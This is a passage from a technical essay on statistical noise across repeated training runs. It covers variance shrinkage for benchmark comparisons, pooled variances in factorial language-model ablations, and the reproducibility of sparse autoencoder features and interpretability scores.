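| GSM8K (word problems) | 15.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.34 |
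| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 25.0% | 7.6% | 4.0% | 0.54 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 1.96 |
| MBPP (programming) | 25.1% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 1.26 |

Relative noise exaggerates the differences between benchmarks, because dividing by the mean score makes any benchmark with low scores look noisy. At 13 billion parameters, Minerva MATH has 25 times the relative noise of HellaSwag, but only about twice the noise in points. A t-test on ordinary scores uses points, so the last column is the relevant one for shrinkage. The noise also changes with model size, so it is risky to estimate the prior on small models and apply it to large ones.

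These figures allow a rough estimate of d0. Across all 29 individual benchmarks, the logs of the score variances, with scores measured in points, have a variance of 1.66. Sampling error from 30 checkpoints accounts for 0.07 of that, if the checkpoints are independent. Setting the remaining 1.59 equal to ψ′(d0/2) gives d0 ≈ 2.0.

| Benchmarks | Number | Typical noise, in points | d0 for scores in points | d0 for relative scores |
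|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge and reading | 18 | 0.49 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics and programming | 11 | 1.07 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

With d0 = 2 and three runs per arm, the prior gets a third of the weight and the degrees of freedom rise from 4 to 6. The t threshold for p = 0.05 falls from 2.78 to 2.45, so a typical interval gets about 12% shorter. Without shrinkage, a fourth run in each arm would also give six degrees of freedom, and it would reduce the standard error, making the interval about 24% shorter. Shrinkage helps more at stricter significance levels. With a Bonferroni correction for 29 benchmarks, it lowers the t threshold by 28%, from 7.5 to 5.4.

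For a mixed set of benchmarks, shrinkage looks useful but helps less than one more run per arm at the usual threshold. This conclusion is tentative. Even if the log variances are close to normal, with 29 benchmarks d0 could be anywhere from roughly 1.4 to 3, and the estimate assumes that checkpoint noise resembles seed noise. The correlations between checkpoint noise and seed noise are weaker support for that assumption than they look, because both were divided by the same mean scores, which would create some correlation anyway.

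A single odd score can easily distort a variance. MMLU's relative noise at 7 billion parameters is 2.3%, higher than at any other size. When Heineman and colleagues chose five of the 30 checkpoints at random, the standard deviation for MMLU was less than twice that of all 30 in 83% of cases. Five checkpoints chosen from 30 also have an 83% chance of missing any particular one, so a single odd checkpoint probably explains the excess noise.

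### Making the prior fit better

A higher d0 requires either measures with more similar noise levels or something that predicts which measures are noisy. Splitting the benchmarks into groups helps a little. Mathematics and programming benchmarks have about twice the noise of the others, but their noise levels are more similar to each other, so a prior fitted to them alone would get over half the weight with three runs per arm. However, d0 is even less certain when estimated from a group of 11 benchmarks.

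Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, ran four language models on the same question-answering test in different languages and sampled five answers per question. They call the resulting variation "seed-to-seed", but they did not retrain the models. If every language had the same true standard deviation, estimates from five samples would still have a spread of about 36% of their mean. The spread across languages was between 27% and 44% for three of the models, which is about what chance would produce, and 62% for the fourth. So translations of one test may be similar enough to share most of their variance information, at least for noise from sampling answers, even though different benchmarks are not.

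The number of questions in a benchmark is a poor predictor of its noise. Heineman and colleagues used an automatic question writer to build a benchmark of about 30,000 questions, and its checkpoint noise was higher than that of a 300-question subset of ARC Easy, a school science test. More questions did reduce noise on most of the benchmarks they examined, but with diminishing returns after about a thousand.

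Checkpoint noise may predict variance better than the mean score does. An analyst could use it in place of the mean score in limma-trend, so that benchmarks whose scores fluctuate more between checkpoints get a higher prior variance. Taking the checkpoints from a run outside the comparison would avoid any dependence on the scores being tested. If checkpoint noise explained 80% of the true differences in log variance, d0 would rise from 2 to about 7, but 80% is optimistic given how Heineman and colleagues calculated their correlations. They did not try this approach.

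### The same runs, different measures

Variance also differs greatly within single experiments. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained one version of a Greek-reasoning model with three seeds and recorded several measures for each run.

| Measure | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 | 4.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 | 11.3 |
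| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% | 20 points |
| Median length of reasoning, in words | 132 | 148 | 152 | 11 |

The average covers mathematics, commonsense and logic. If the three count equally, the logic score accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first two runs. The length of the reasoning hardly changed, and all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek. The paper concludes that accuracy is too noisy for comparing its training recipes, while these behavioural measures are stable enough. Three runs support that only weakly, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation of accuracy runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The share of text in Greek also had little room to vary, since it was near its maximum.

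The paper's twofold gap between training and sampling variance comes from comparing the 7.7-point range between seeds with a sampling margin of ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. On a like-for-like basis, the standard deviation between seeds was about 2.5 times that standard error, so the variance between seeds was more than six times the sampling variance.

Shrinkage would not have fixed this experiment, because one bad run inflated several variances at once and so would have raised the prior variance as well.

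Reveron-Fonseca had 30 seeds for each of two grid-world agents, enough to calculate how many runs each measure requires. The table gives the number of paired seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, with one evaluation per run.

| Measure | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Average success over the whole of training | 2 | 3 | 9 |
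| Whether the agent learned the task (yes or no) | 24 | 93 | 369 |

All three measures come from the same runs, but the number of seeds they need differs by a factor of about 40. Average success over training varies less because it combines 21 evaluations, but it depends on learning speed as well as final performance, so a 5-point gap in it means something different. The calculations apply only to the 64 maps used for testing. Estimating the gap to within 5 points on new maps would take 178 seeds instead of 21, because 64 maps are too few to represent all possible ones.

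The study's separation of noise sources suggests an improvement to shrinkage. For the agent without memory, the variance of a run's final success rate splits into

0.0032 (seed) + 0.0184/64 (seed × map) + 0.1313/64 (evaluation) = 0.0055,

with success measured from 0 to 1. The evaluation term alone gives a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Someone with only three runs per arm could measure that term accurately by replaying the finished networks many times, at little cost. They would then know that the true standard deviation of single-evaluation scores cannot be below 4.5 points, however closely three runs happen to agree. The moderated t-test has to infer such a limit from other measures, and here the analyst can measure it directly. Only the part that comes from training would still need shrinkage.

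### Pooling runs from different configurations

Of these studies, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) is the closest to variance shrinkage. It pools variances completely. The study tests five changes to a small language model with about 51 million active parameters: an attention gate, the Muon optimiser, extra normalisation, a mixture of experts (layers that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks), and a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with another kind of memory. Sengupta trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds each, and compared their final loss in nats per token, where lower is better.

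Two runs give one degree of freedom, so no single configuration has a usable error bar. Sengupta therefore assumed that all configurations have the same between-seed variance. The hybrid-only configuration had five completed runs, with sample variance s_H². Each of the other 15 had a pair of runs that differed by some amount δ. The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, so the pooled estimate is

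σ̂² = (4 × s_H² + ½ × Σδ²)/19.

The five hybrid runs contribute four of the 19 degrees of freedom, and the 15 pairs contribute one each. The estimate is σ̂ = 0.0036 nats. Assuming normal scores, the 95% interval for the true σ is about 0.0027 to 0.0053, far narrower than any single pair of runs could give.

To measure the effect of one change, Sengupta compares the 16 runs that have it with the 16 that don't. The standard error of that difference is

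σ̂ × √(1/16 + 1/16) = 0.0013.

Four of the five changes had effects larger than the margin of ±0.0043 nats, which is corrected for 15 comparisons. The mixture of experts reduced the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and extra normalisation by 0.019. The gate made almost no difference on average, although it reduced the loss by 0.019 in a single run when added alone to the unmodified model. Six of the ten interactions between changes also exceeded the margin.

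Before repeating the runs, Sengupta used Lenth's method, which estimates noise from a single seed by assuming that most of the true effects are zero. In the first seed's published results, the median size of the 15 effects is 0.0094, and multiplying by 1.5 gives a first estimate of 0.0141. The method then discards every effect above 2.5 times that estimate, which removes the three largest. The median of the remaining 12 is 0.0068, and multiplying by 1.5 again gives a final estimate of 0.0102.

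This figure is the standard error of an effect, so it should not be compared directly with 0.0036, which is the standard deviation of a run. With one seed, an effect is the difference between the means of two groups of eight runs, and its standard error is half the standard deviation of a run. Lenth's method therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats, almost six times the estimate from repeated runs. Lenth's estimate was too high because most of the effects were real and the method treated the smaller ones as noise.

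Sengupta warns that two seeds per configuration cannot establish whether the variances are equal. The assumption that they are equal matters much less for the average effects than for a comparison of two particular configurations, where a noisy configuration would get an error bar that is too short. Every run has the same weight in every average effect, so if the runs are independent, the correct standard error depends only on the average variance of the 16 configurations. The pooled estimate is close to that average but gives the hybrid extra weight, because the hybrid contributes 4 of the 19 degrees of freedom and only a sixteenth of the runs. If the hybrid were unusually stable, the margin would be too small.

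The other caveat is that runs with the same seed saw the same data in the same order, so their errors may be related. The published results allow a partial check. If the second seed had raised the loss equally for every configuration, the shift would have cancelled out of the effects but not out of the pairs used to estimate σ̂. The differences between the two seeds' effects imply a standard deviation of 0.0038, close to the published 0.0036, and any shift common to all configurations was at most about 0.002 nats. The shared data therefore do not seem to have distorted the average error bar, but whether particular changes respond to the data order in related ways can't be determined from two seeds.

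This approach shares variance information between arms, whereas the moderated t-test shares it between measures. The two can be combined. If Sengupta's models had also been scored on 29 benchmarks, each benchmark would have had its own pooled variance with 19 degrees of freedom. A prior with d0 = 2 would then get less than 10% of the weight, so shrinkage would make little difference. An experiment with many arms may therefore not need shrinkage, provided that the arms are equally variable. Shrinkage helps most when comparing only two arms, because there are no other configurations to borrow from.

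### Pairing seeds

With only three runs per arm, shrinkage lowers the correlation above which pairing runs by seed shortens the interval, from 0.58 without shrinkage to 0.22 with d0 = 2 and 0.07 with d0 = 6. These figures assume that the paired differences have the same d0 as the separate arms. Estimating d0 for the differences would be harder, because each measure's variance would have only two degrees of freedom.

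Network comparisons show little sign of reaching even these lower correlations. Pairing appeared to give no benefit in the grid-world study. Sengupta's configurations shared their data, which should have favoured pairing, but their scores showed little tendency to rise or fall together between the two seeds. Anyone planning to pair can check the correlation in a previous experiment with more runs.

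### Adjusting for training logs

Huang tried to get more precision from the records that every training run produces. If runs with a low validation loss early in training tend to finish with high accuracy, the early loss predicts part of the variation between runs. For each run with final accuracy Y and early loss X, the adjusted score is

Y − θ × (X − mean of X),

where θ is the slope of a regression of Y on X. Huang fits θ separately in each arm, because the arms may differ in early loss for reasons that are part of the effect under study. If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, the adjustment removes a share ρ² of the variance, minus a loss of about 1/n from estimating θ with n runs.

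The main test used validation loss a third of the way through training, a choice made in advance. With 50 runs per arm, the intervals for eight of nine comparisons between architectures got narrower, by 1.9% to 8.8%. With ten runs per arm, all nine intervals got wider. Huang also tried choosing the predictor most correlated with final accuracy from between 672 and 1,719 candidates in the logs. On runs not used to choose the predictor, this increased the variance in six of the nine cells.

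Three runs per arm are too few for this method. The gains at 50 runs are also doubtful, because Huang keeps the raw difference in means as the estimate and changes only its standard error. The mean of X comes from the same runs, so the adjustment averages to zero and leaves the estimated difference as uncertain as before. The smaller standard error therefore makes the interval too short.

Huang's main check could not reveal this. It drew subsets of the 50 runs and counted how often an interval contained the mean of all 50. Because those 50 include the subset, the subset's mean is closer to their mean than to the true mean. With ten runs, this alone would raise the coverage of a perfect 95% interval to about 97%, which is what Huang found for the unadjusted intervals. A second check split 50 runs of the same model into two groups and tested for a difference. False positives averaged 5.2%,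 but they reached 7.1% for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, where the adjustment had removed 13.6% of the variance. Underestimating the variance by that much would give a false positive rate of about 7%.

The method would be valid if the mean of X were known from other runs. A laboratory could train extra runs for only the first third and use them to estimate that mean. With n full runs, N runs in total and a known θ, the variance of an arm's mean score becomes

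σ² × ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N).

Suppose ρ² = 0.3, close to the 30% in the strongest of Huang's plotted examples. Three full runs plus six that stop after a third of training use as much compute as five full runs, but give a variance of 0.27σ² instead of 0.20σ². For a fixed amount of compute, adding partial runs can lower the variance only if ρ² is larger than the fraction of training they require, here a third.

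Huang mentions shrinkage and partial pooling as possible ways to stabilise the slopes but does not test them. A study with many benchmarks could shrink their slopes toward a common value, since they all share the same early loss. That would reduce the error from estimating θ, but the mean of X would still be unknown.

### Averaging checkpoints and changing the score

Heineman and colleagues tested whether small models could predict which of two training data sets would give the better large model. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. The averaging reduces variance within each run, so it can be used with any number of seeds and before any shrinkage.

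Replacing the usual score with bits per byte, which measures how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead of whether it produces that answer, had a much larger effect. For models with one billion parameters, the change raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. When models with 150 million parameters were used to predict results for the larger ones, the share of correct predictions on GSM8K rose from 46% to 76.7%.

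Much of this gain comes from small models that can hardly solve the problems, so their ordinary scores are close to zero and contain little information, and shrinkage can't add any. But bits per byte measures something different from accuracy, and a training method could raise the probability of correct answers without making the model produce more of them. An analyst who wants to know about accuracy could use bits per byte to choose which methods deserve more runs, then compare their accuracy with the error bars those runs allow.

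## Interpretability scores from repeated runs

Researchers also retrain the tools they use to look inside networks. The most common such tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, a typical SAE computes

z = TopK(Wx + a), x̂ = Vz + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Each column of V is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts W, V, a and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. The language model stays fixed, so the between-seed variance comes from retraining the SAE and not from retraining the model.

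Some scores summarise a whole SAE, such as its average reconstruction error. Every run has one such score, so an analyst can treat it like a benchmark score. Other scores describe one feature, such as how well a written explanation predicts when the feature is active. These are harder to compare across runs because the order of the features is arbitrary. Feature 4,017 in one run is unrelated to feature 4,017 in another, and may have no counterpart there.

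### Noise in whole-SAE metrics

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests, most of which are in the SAEBench suite. *Sparse probing* measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French, from only k SAE features. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, deletes the N features most associated with the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) deletes the N features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers still work.

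Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first measured how much these scores move when nothing is retrained. He evaluated one fixed SAE five times, changing only the random choices within the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, the difference between two single scores has an estimated standard deviation of s√2. With four degrees of freedom, the smallest difference that reaches p = 0.05 is

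2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s.

For sae-probes with k = 5, s is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008. For SCR with 500 deleted features, s is 0.022 and the threshold is about 0.09. Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold, but by less than the appendix states. Its formula for S evaluations, t × s × √(2/S), gives 2.27s for three evaluations and 1.46s for five. The appendix lists 1.6s and 1.0s because it leaves out the √2 when calculating them.

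Applying these thresholds to other SAEs assumes that they are equally noisy. Chanin says the noise differs between SAEs by up to about twofold, but his tables contain much larger gaps. For SCR with 500 deleted features, the standard deviation is 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2. The threshold for the GPT-2 SAE would be 0.24 instead of 0.09.

Even with a correct threshold, researchers can only tell whether two particular SAEs differ. To find out whether one training method is better than another, they have to train more SAEs.

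### Four variants, three seeds

Chanin did this for four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, a design in which the first part of the dictionary must also work as a smaller dictionary on its own. The variants differ in how many such parts each training step uses. He trained each variant with three seeds and scored it on 34 metrics, averaging over nine checkpoints per run.

Nine of the 34 metrics had a different best variant for each seed. Winners picked at random would all differ in 3/8 of cases, or for about 13 metrics, and Chanin notes that the count is no evidence of anything beyond chance. Another nine metrics had the same winner for all three seeds, which is more informative because random picks would give only about two. Many of the 34 metrics are closely related, however, so neither count is as precise as it would be for independent metrics.

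He also divided each metric's variance into three shares: differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. Seven metrics had a variant share above 20%, which he treats as reliable evidence that the variants differ. He chose that bar by simulating scores with independent noise at every checkpoint and no extra variation between seeds. Real SAEs do vary between seeds, and this alone makes the averages of four identical variants differ. With three seeds each, the expected variance of those averages is a third of the seed variance. The usual analysis of variance therefore calculates

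F = 3 × (variance between variants)/(variance between seeds).

With four variants and three seeds, F has to exceed 4.07 for p < 0.05. The table applies this test to six of the metrics, using the published shares. The F values are approximate because the shares are rounded to two decimals.

| Metric | Variant share | Seed share | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 10 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 8 |
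| RAVEL disentangle (editing one attribute without changing others) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| SCR, 20 features deleted | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| KL divergence (change in the model's predictions) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 9 |
| TPP, 500 features deleted | 0.05 | 0.01 | 9 or more |

RAVEL disentangle exceeds the 20% threshold, but seed noise could plausibly explain the differences between its variants. KL divergence and TPP with 500 deletions fall below the threshold, even though their variants differ clearly compared with the variation between seeds. Their shares are low because the scores drift during training, which adds checkpoint variance that has little to do with choosing a variant.

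A reproducible difference can still be misleading. TPP scores with 500 deletions get worse as an SAE trains, so less trained SAEs seem to score better on this metric. Using more seeds or applying shrinkage would not correct that.

### Which metrics could share a prior

Shrinkage would help most in a comparison of only two variants, but the metrics would first need a common scale. Multiplying one metric by 100 doesn't change its ordinary t-statistic, but it can change the t-statistic after shrinkage because the shrunken variance also depends on the other metrics' variances.

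The published shares do not give the seed variances in the metrics' own units, so the best available guide is the evaluation noise. Applying Smyth's formulas to the 25 standard deviations for the SAE that supplied the thresholds gives d0 of about 1.1 and s0 of about 0.004. The prior would get only a fifth of the weight, but it would still move some thresholds in the wrong direction. The threshold for sae-probes with k = 5 would rise from 0.008 to 0.009, and the one for SCR with 500 deletions would fall from 0.086 to 0.071. Across the other three SAEs that Chanin tested, the typical standard deviation is 0.0014 for sae-probes and 0.025 for SCR. Those values give no reason to think that the original estimate was too low for sae-probes or too high for SCR.

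A better approach is to divide each metric by its typical noise on other SAEs before shrinking. For the 22 metrics with results on all four SAEs, this would raise d0 to about 2.3 and give the prior 37% of the weight. These figures are rough because the published standard deviations are rounded to three decimals and evaluation noise may not resemble seed noise. An analyst with seed variances from earlier retraining experiments could use those instead.

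Metrics from the same family, such as SCR with 50 and with 100 deletions, use the same two datasets, so their errors are likely to be similar. Including them all under a shared prior makes d0 look better estimated than it is. Accuracies on many separate probing datasets would be more useful, since they share a scale and at least use different data. The 113 datasets in sae-probes could provide these accuracies if scored individually, although Chanin reports only their averages.

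### Finding the same feature in another run

To compare individual features, researchers must first match them. They usually measure the cosine similarity between two feature directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs even dissimilar features, so researchers also set a minimum similarity, often 0.7, for a pair to count as a match.

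Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this procedure twice for each pair of SAEs, once on the encoder directions (the rows of W) and once on the decoder directions (the columns of V). A feature counted as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both similarities were at least 0.7. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Two seeds shared 42% of features with a dictionary of 32,768 features on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% with a dictionary of 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B.

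They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of features appeared in only one of the nine. Overlap decreased with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and increased with longer training. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty had more features in common than TopK SAEs did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each feature's probability of reappearing. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, chose one as an anchor, and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. The higher figure may reflect the different model, the smaller dictionary, or the looser rule, which ignored the encoder. Requiring a one-to-one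 pairing made almost no difference.

Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. If every feature had a 75% chance of appearing in each new run, 24% would appear in all six runs of a three-against-three comparison. If three quarters of features always reappeared and the rest never did, 75% would appear in all six. The real distribution is closer to the second case, so adding runs reduces the number of features shared by all runs less than the average reappearance rate suggests.

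Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model has a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them in order of how often they occur. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn text into vectors. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% had a match in every larger SAE for one model and 69.4% for the other. When they trained SAEs with 16,384 features each on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15%.

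| What differs between the SAEs | Dictionary size | Directions with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M) | 32,768 | 42% |
| Seed (Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B) | 131,072 | 30% |
| Seed (Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2) | 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Dictionary size (Peng and colleagues) | 4,096 against every larger size | 69% and 73% |
| Training data (Peng and colleagues) | 16,384 | 26% to 59% |

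The high persistence across sizes is compatible with the low overlap between large SAEs. The 72.6% of 4,096 features that had a match come to about 3,000, or 2.3% of a dictionary with 131,072 features. Large SAEs could all contain the same few thousand common features and still differ in most of their rare ones. Peng and colleagues found that more prevalent features were more likely to persist, but their experiment does not measure seed dependence directly, so it does not show how much of a large dictionary would survive retraining.

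### How matching distorts the variance

If an analyst keeps only the features that match in all six runs and calculates a between-seed variance for each, those variances will tend to underestimate how much feature scores vary under retraining. A feature fails to match in a run where its direction changed a lot. If its score changes along with its direction, the matching rule removes the most unusual scores.

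An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and a feature stops matching a fixed reference whenever its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations from its usual value. Each run then has an 87% chance of a match, and 42% of features match in all six runs. The score variance among those features is 55% of the true variance. If the change in score has a correlation of 0.5 with the change in direction, it is 89% of the true variance. None of the matching studies measured this bias for real features, so its size is unknown.

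Matched features also differ from the rest. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more seeds had higher explanation scores on average. In the GPT-2 experiment, features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs were active on 0.44% of text positions, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared in at most 5% of runs. A prior fitted to matched features therefore describes a relatively stable, frequently active group and would describe other features poorly.

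A test between two arms can still be valid despite this bias. If the analyst matches every run in both arms to the same reference, selection reduces both the estimated variance and the variance of the difference in means, and the two effects roughly cancel. The test then applies only to features that survive retraining.

The test does go wrong if each arm has its own reference run. All runs in an arm then resemble that arm's reference, so their scores are correlated with each other but not with those in the other arm. Suppose the correlation is r. With three runs per arm, the variance of the difference in means is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

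(1 + 2r)/(1 − r).

At r = 0.3 this is 2.3, and the false positive rate of an ordinary t-test rises from 5% to 14%. Shrinkage with d0 = 6 would raise it further, to 17%. Every feature's variance is too low by the same proportion, so the prior variance is also too low, and the extra degrees of freedom lower the threshold.

A safer reference is an SAE from outside the comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built new SAEs from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. An analyst could match all six runs to an SAE built this way, although the researchers did not use theirs for this purpose.

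Shared seeds can also distort matching. Paulo and Belrose learned that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, had initialized all of them with the same random seed. They suspect that an earlier report of good matches between SAEs from neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed. Reusing initial weights in both arms, as in a paired design, could make features match across arms more often than independent training would.

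Matching also hides large effects. If a new training method removes a feature or substantially changes its direction, the feature has no match in that arm and drops out of the analysis. The analyst should therefore report each run's match rate, which is a whole-SAE metric and can be compared between arms like any other.

### Scoring a subspace

A feature without a match may still reflect something that appears in another run. For example, if the model represents some information in a plane, many different pairs of directions span that plane. Each seed may produce a different pair, so the individual directions would not match across runs even though the plane is the same.

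Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with artificial 32-dimensional data containing 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. Across seeds, SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Unstable features in GPT-2 were also more concentrated than stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills, was 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions of one seed's unstable features also described the unstable features of other seeds well.

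This is good evidence for shared structure, but a random subspace with 60% of the space's dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of any set of directions, so a high overlap is weaker evidence here than it would be for a single plane. The artificial data show that the proposed mechanism can produce unstable features, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

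A subspace score can avoid the arbitrary choice of directions. If the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the amount of an activation x that lies in it is

‖Pᵀx‖².

Rotating the vectors within the subspace leaves this value unchanged, so two runs that represent the same subspace with different features would get the same score. However, a subspace is harder to interpret than a feature. Scoring subspaces also replaces thousands of measures with a few, which leaves less information for estimating a variance prior.

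For some questions, the unmatched features may not matter much. In the GPT-2 experiment, removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The researchers removed fewer stable features because those are more active. A match rate weights every feature equally, so it understates how reproducible SAEs are in what they reconstruct.

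### Keeping the units fixed

Researchers studying how training changed a model can avoid matching features by training one SAE on the original model and applying it to every later version. Feature 4,017 then has the same definition in each run, and between-seed variance comes from retraining the model.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used this design to study *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished language model. They recorded which pairs of features, one from a layer of Qwen3-1.7B and one from a later layer, tended to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. To compare two versions of the model, they took all the links found in either version and calculated the share found in only one.

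The study compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Distance between two runs | Distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034 to 0.038 | 0.057 to 0.062 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.036 |
| GRPO, 100 to 300 steps | 0.035 to 0.039 | 0.034 to 0.039 |

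The SFT runs are about 0.06 from the original model, but two SFT runs are more than half that far from each other, so a single run could make the method's effect look larger than it is. For DPO and GRPO, the distance between runs is about the same as the distance from the original model.

SFT's average distance from the original is 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between its runs. The p-value is still not tiny, because the six distances between runs all come from four models. Chen and colleagues treat the original as exchangeable with the k fine-tuned runs, so any of the k + 1 models could have been the outlier, and the p-value cannot be proved smaller than 1/(k + 1), or 0.2 for four runs. Comparing two methods gives a stronger result. Each of the four SFT runs is further from the original than any of the four DPO runs. If the methods were equivalent, the probability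 of such a complete separation in either direction would be at most 2/70, or 0.029.

Chen and colleagues reasonably call the DPO and GRPO results non-detections, since they do not rule out an effect. If each run altered a different random set of links, two runs would differ from each other about twice as much as from the original. The observed distances are nearly equal, so the runs may share some changes. Alternatively, the runs may all have altered the same borderline links, which any small disturbance could push in or out of the top 10,000.

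They also found that hardware introduced an error that repeating seeds would not have revealed. Rebuilding the links for the same model on a different type of graphics processor changed them about as much as a new seed did. In an earlier version of the analysis, most of the fine-tuned models had been processed on different hardware from the original model. In that version, the number of DPO runs outside the normal range rose from zero to two to four as training got longer, which looked like a dose effect. With all models on the same hardware, the counts were three, one and three.

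A fixed SAE is well suited to the moderated t-test. The Qwen SAE has 32,768 features, enough to estimate d0 precisely if the features are not too strongly correlated. With four SFT and four DPO runs, each feature would have six degrees of freedom before shrinkage. Chen and colleagues tested the network of links as a whole and did not try the moderated t-test on individual features.

The main risk is that fine-tuning creates something the original SAE cannot represent. They checked that it reconstructed the activations of the original, SFT and GRPO models equally well. An analyst should repeat that check for each arm, since a difference in reconstruction quality could be mistaken for a change in the features.

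| What the analyst scores | What retraining variance it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A metric for the whole SAE | Retraining the SAE | Few metrics, often on different scales |
| Matched features | Retraining the SAE, among features that reappear | Selection lowers the variance and hides features that changed most |
| Subspaces | Retraining the SAE, whichever directions it chose | Few measures, harder to interpret |
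| Features of one fixed SAE | Retraining the model | Misses anything the fixed SAE cannot represent |

### Explanation scores

Automated interpretability, one of the most common ways to score features, adds another source of variance. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation of the feature. A second language model uses the explanation to predict where the feature will be active, and the feature's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

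Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied this procedure in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation, for four kinds of score and about 250 features from each of two language models. Together, these choices accounted for more variance than the choice of SAE did, for every score and both models. For example, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance of one score on Pythia-160M, while differences between SAEs accounted for less than 7%.

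They also calculated the reliability of individual features' scores, meaning the share of variance that reflects stable differences between features. For *detection*, in which the second model picks out texts that activate the feature, reliability across random draws was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the larger Apertus-8B. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, a feature's score would have to be averaged over about 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B to reach a reliability of 0.75. Reliability can also be low because the features are similar in quality, in which case ranking them would be of little use.

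Averages over many features hide this problem. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different text collections, even though the top-ranked features often overlapped little between collections or draws. In the SAEBench results, the average score of the same 1,000 features had a standard deviation of only 0.002 when Chanin rescored them. If errors are independent across features, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a single feature's score.

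Retraining SAEs with new seeds would reveal only part of this variance. If each run gets its own draw of examples, noise from the draw adds to the differences between runs, so the error bar includes it. But a study normally uses one text collection and one explaining model for all its runs. Their effects are the same in every run, so they add nothing to the between-seed variance, however many seeds there are. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the higher-scoring of two SAE designs could change with the kind of score. An analyst with three runs per arm could reduce the noise from the draw with little compute by scoring each feature on many draws before calculating its variance. The analyst would have to repeat the whole comparison with another text collection and explaining model to find out whether the result depends on them.

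A high explanation score is also weak evidence that a feature would reappear with another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2. A far smaller share of features reappeared reliably across seeds than in SAEs for the trained model, and unstable features dominated. The features' explanations could still get high detection scores.

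## Where network outputs break the assumptions

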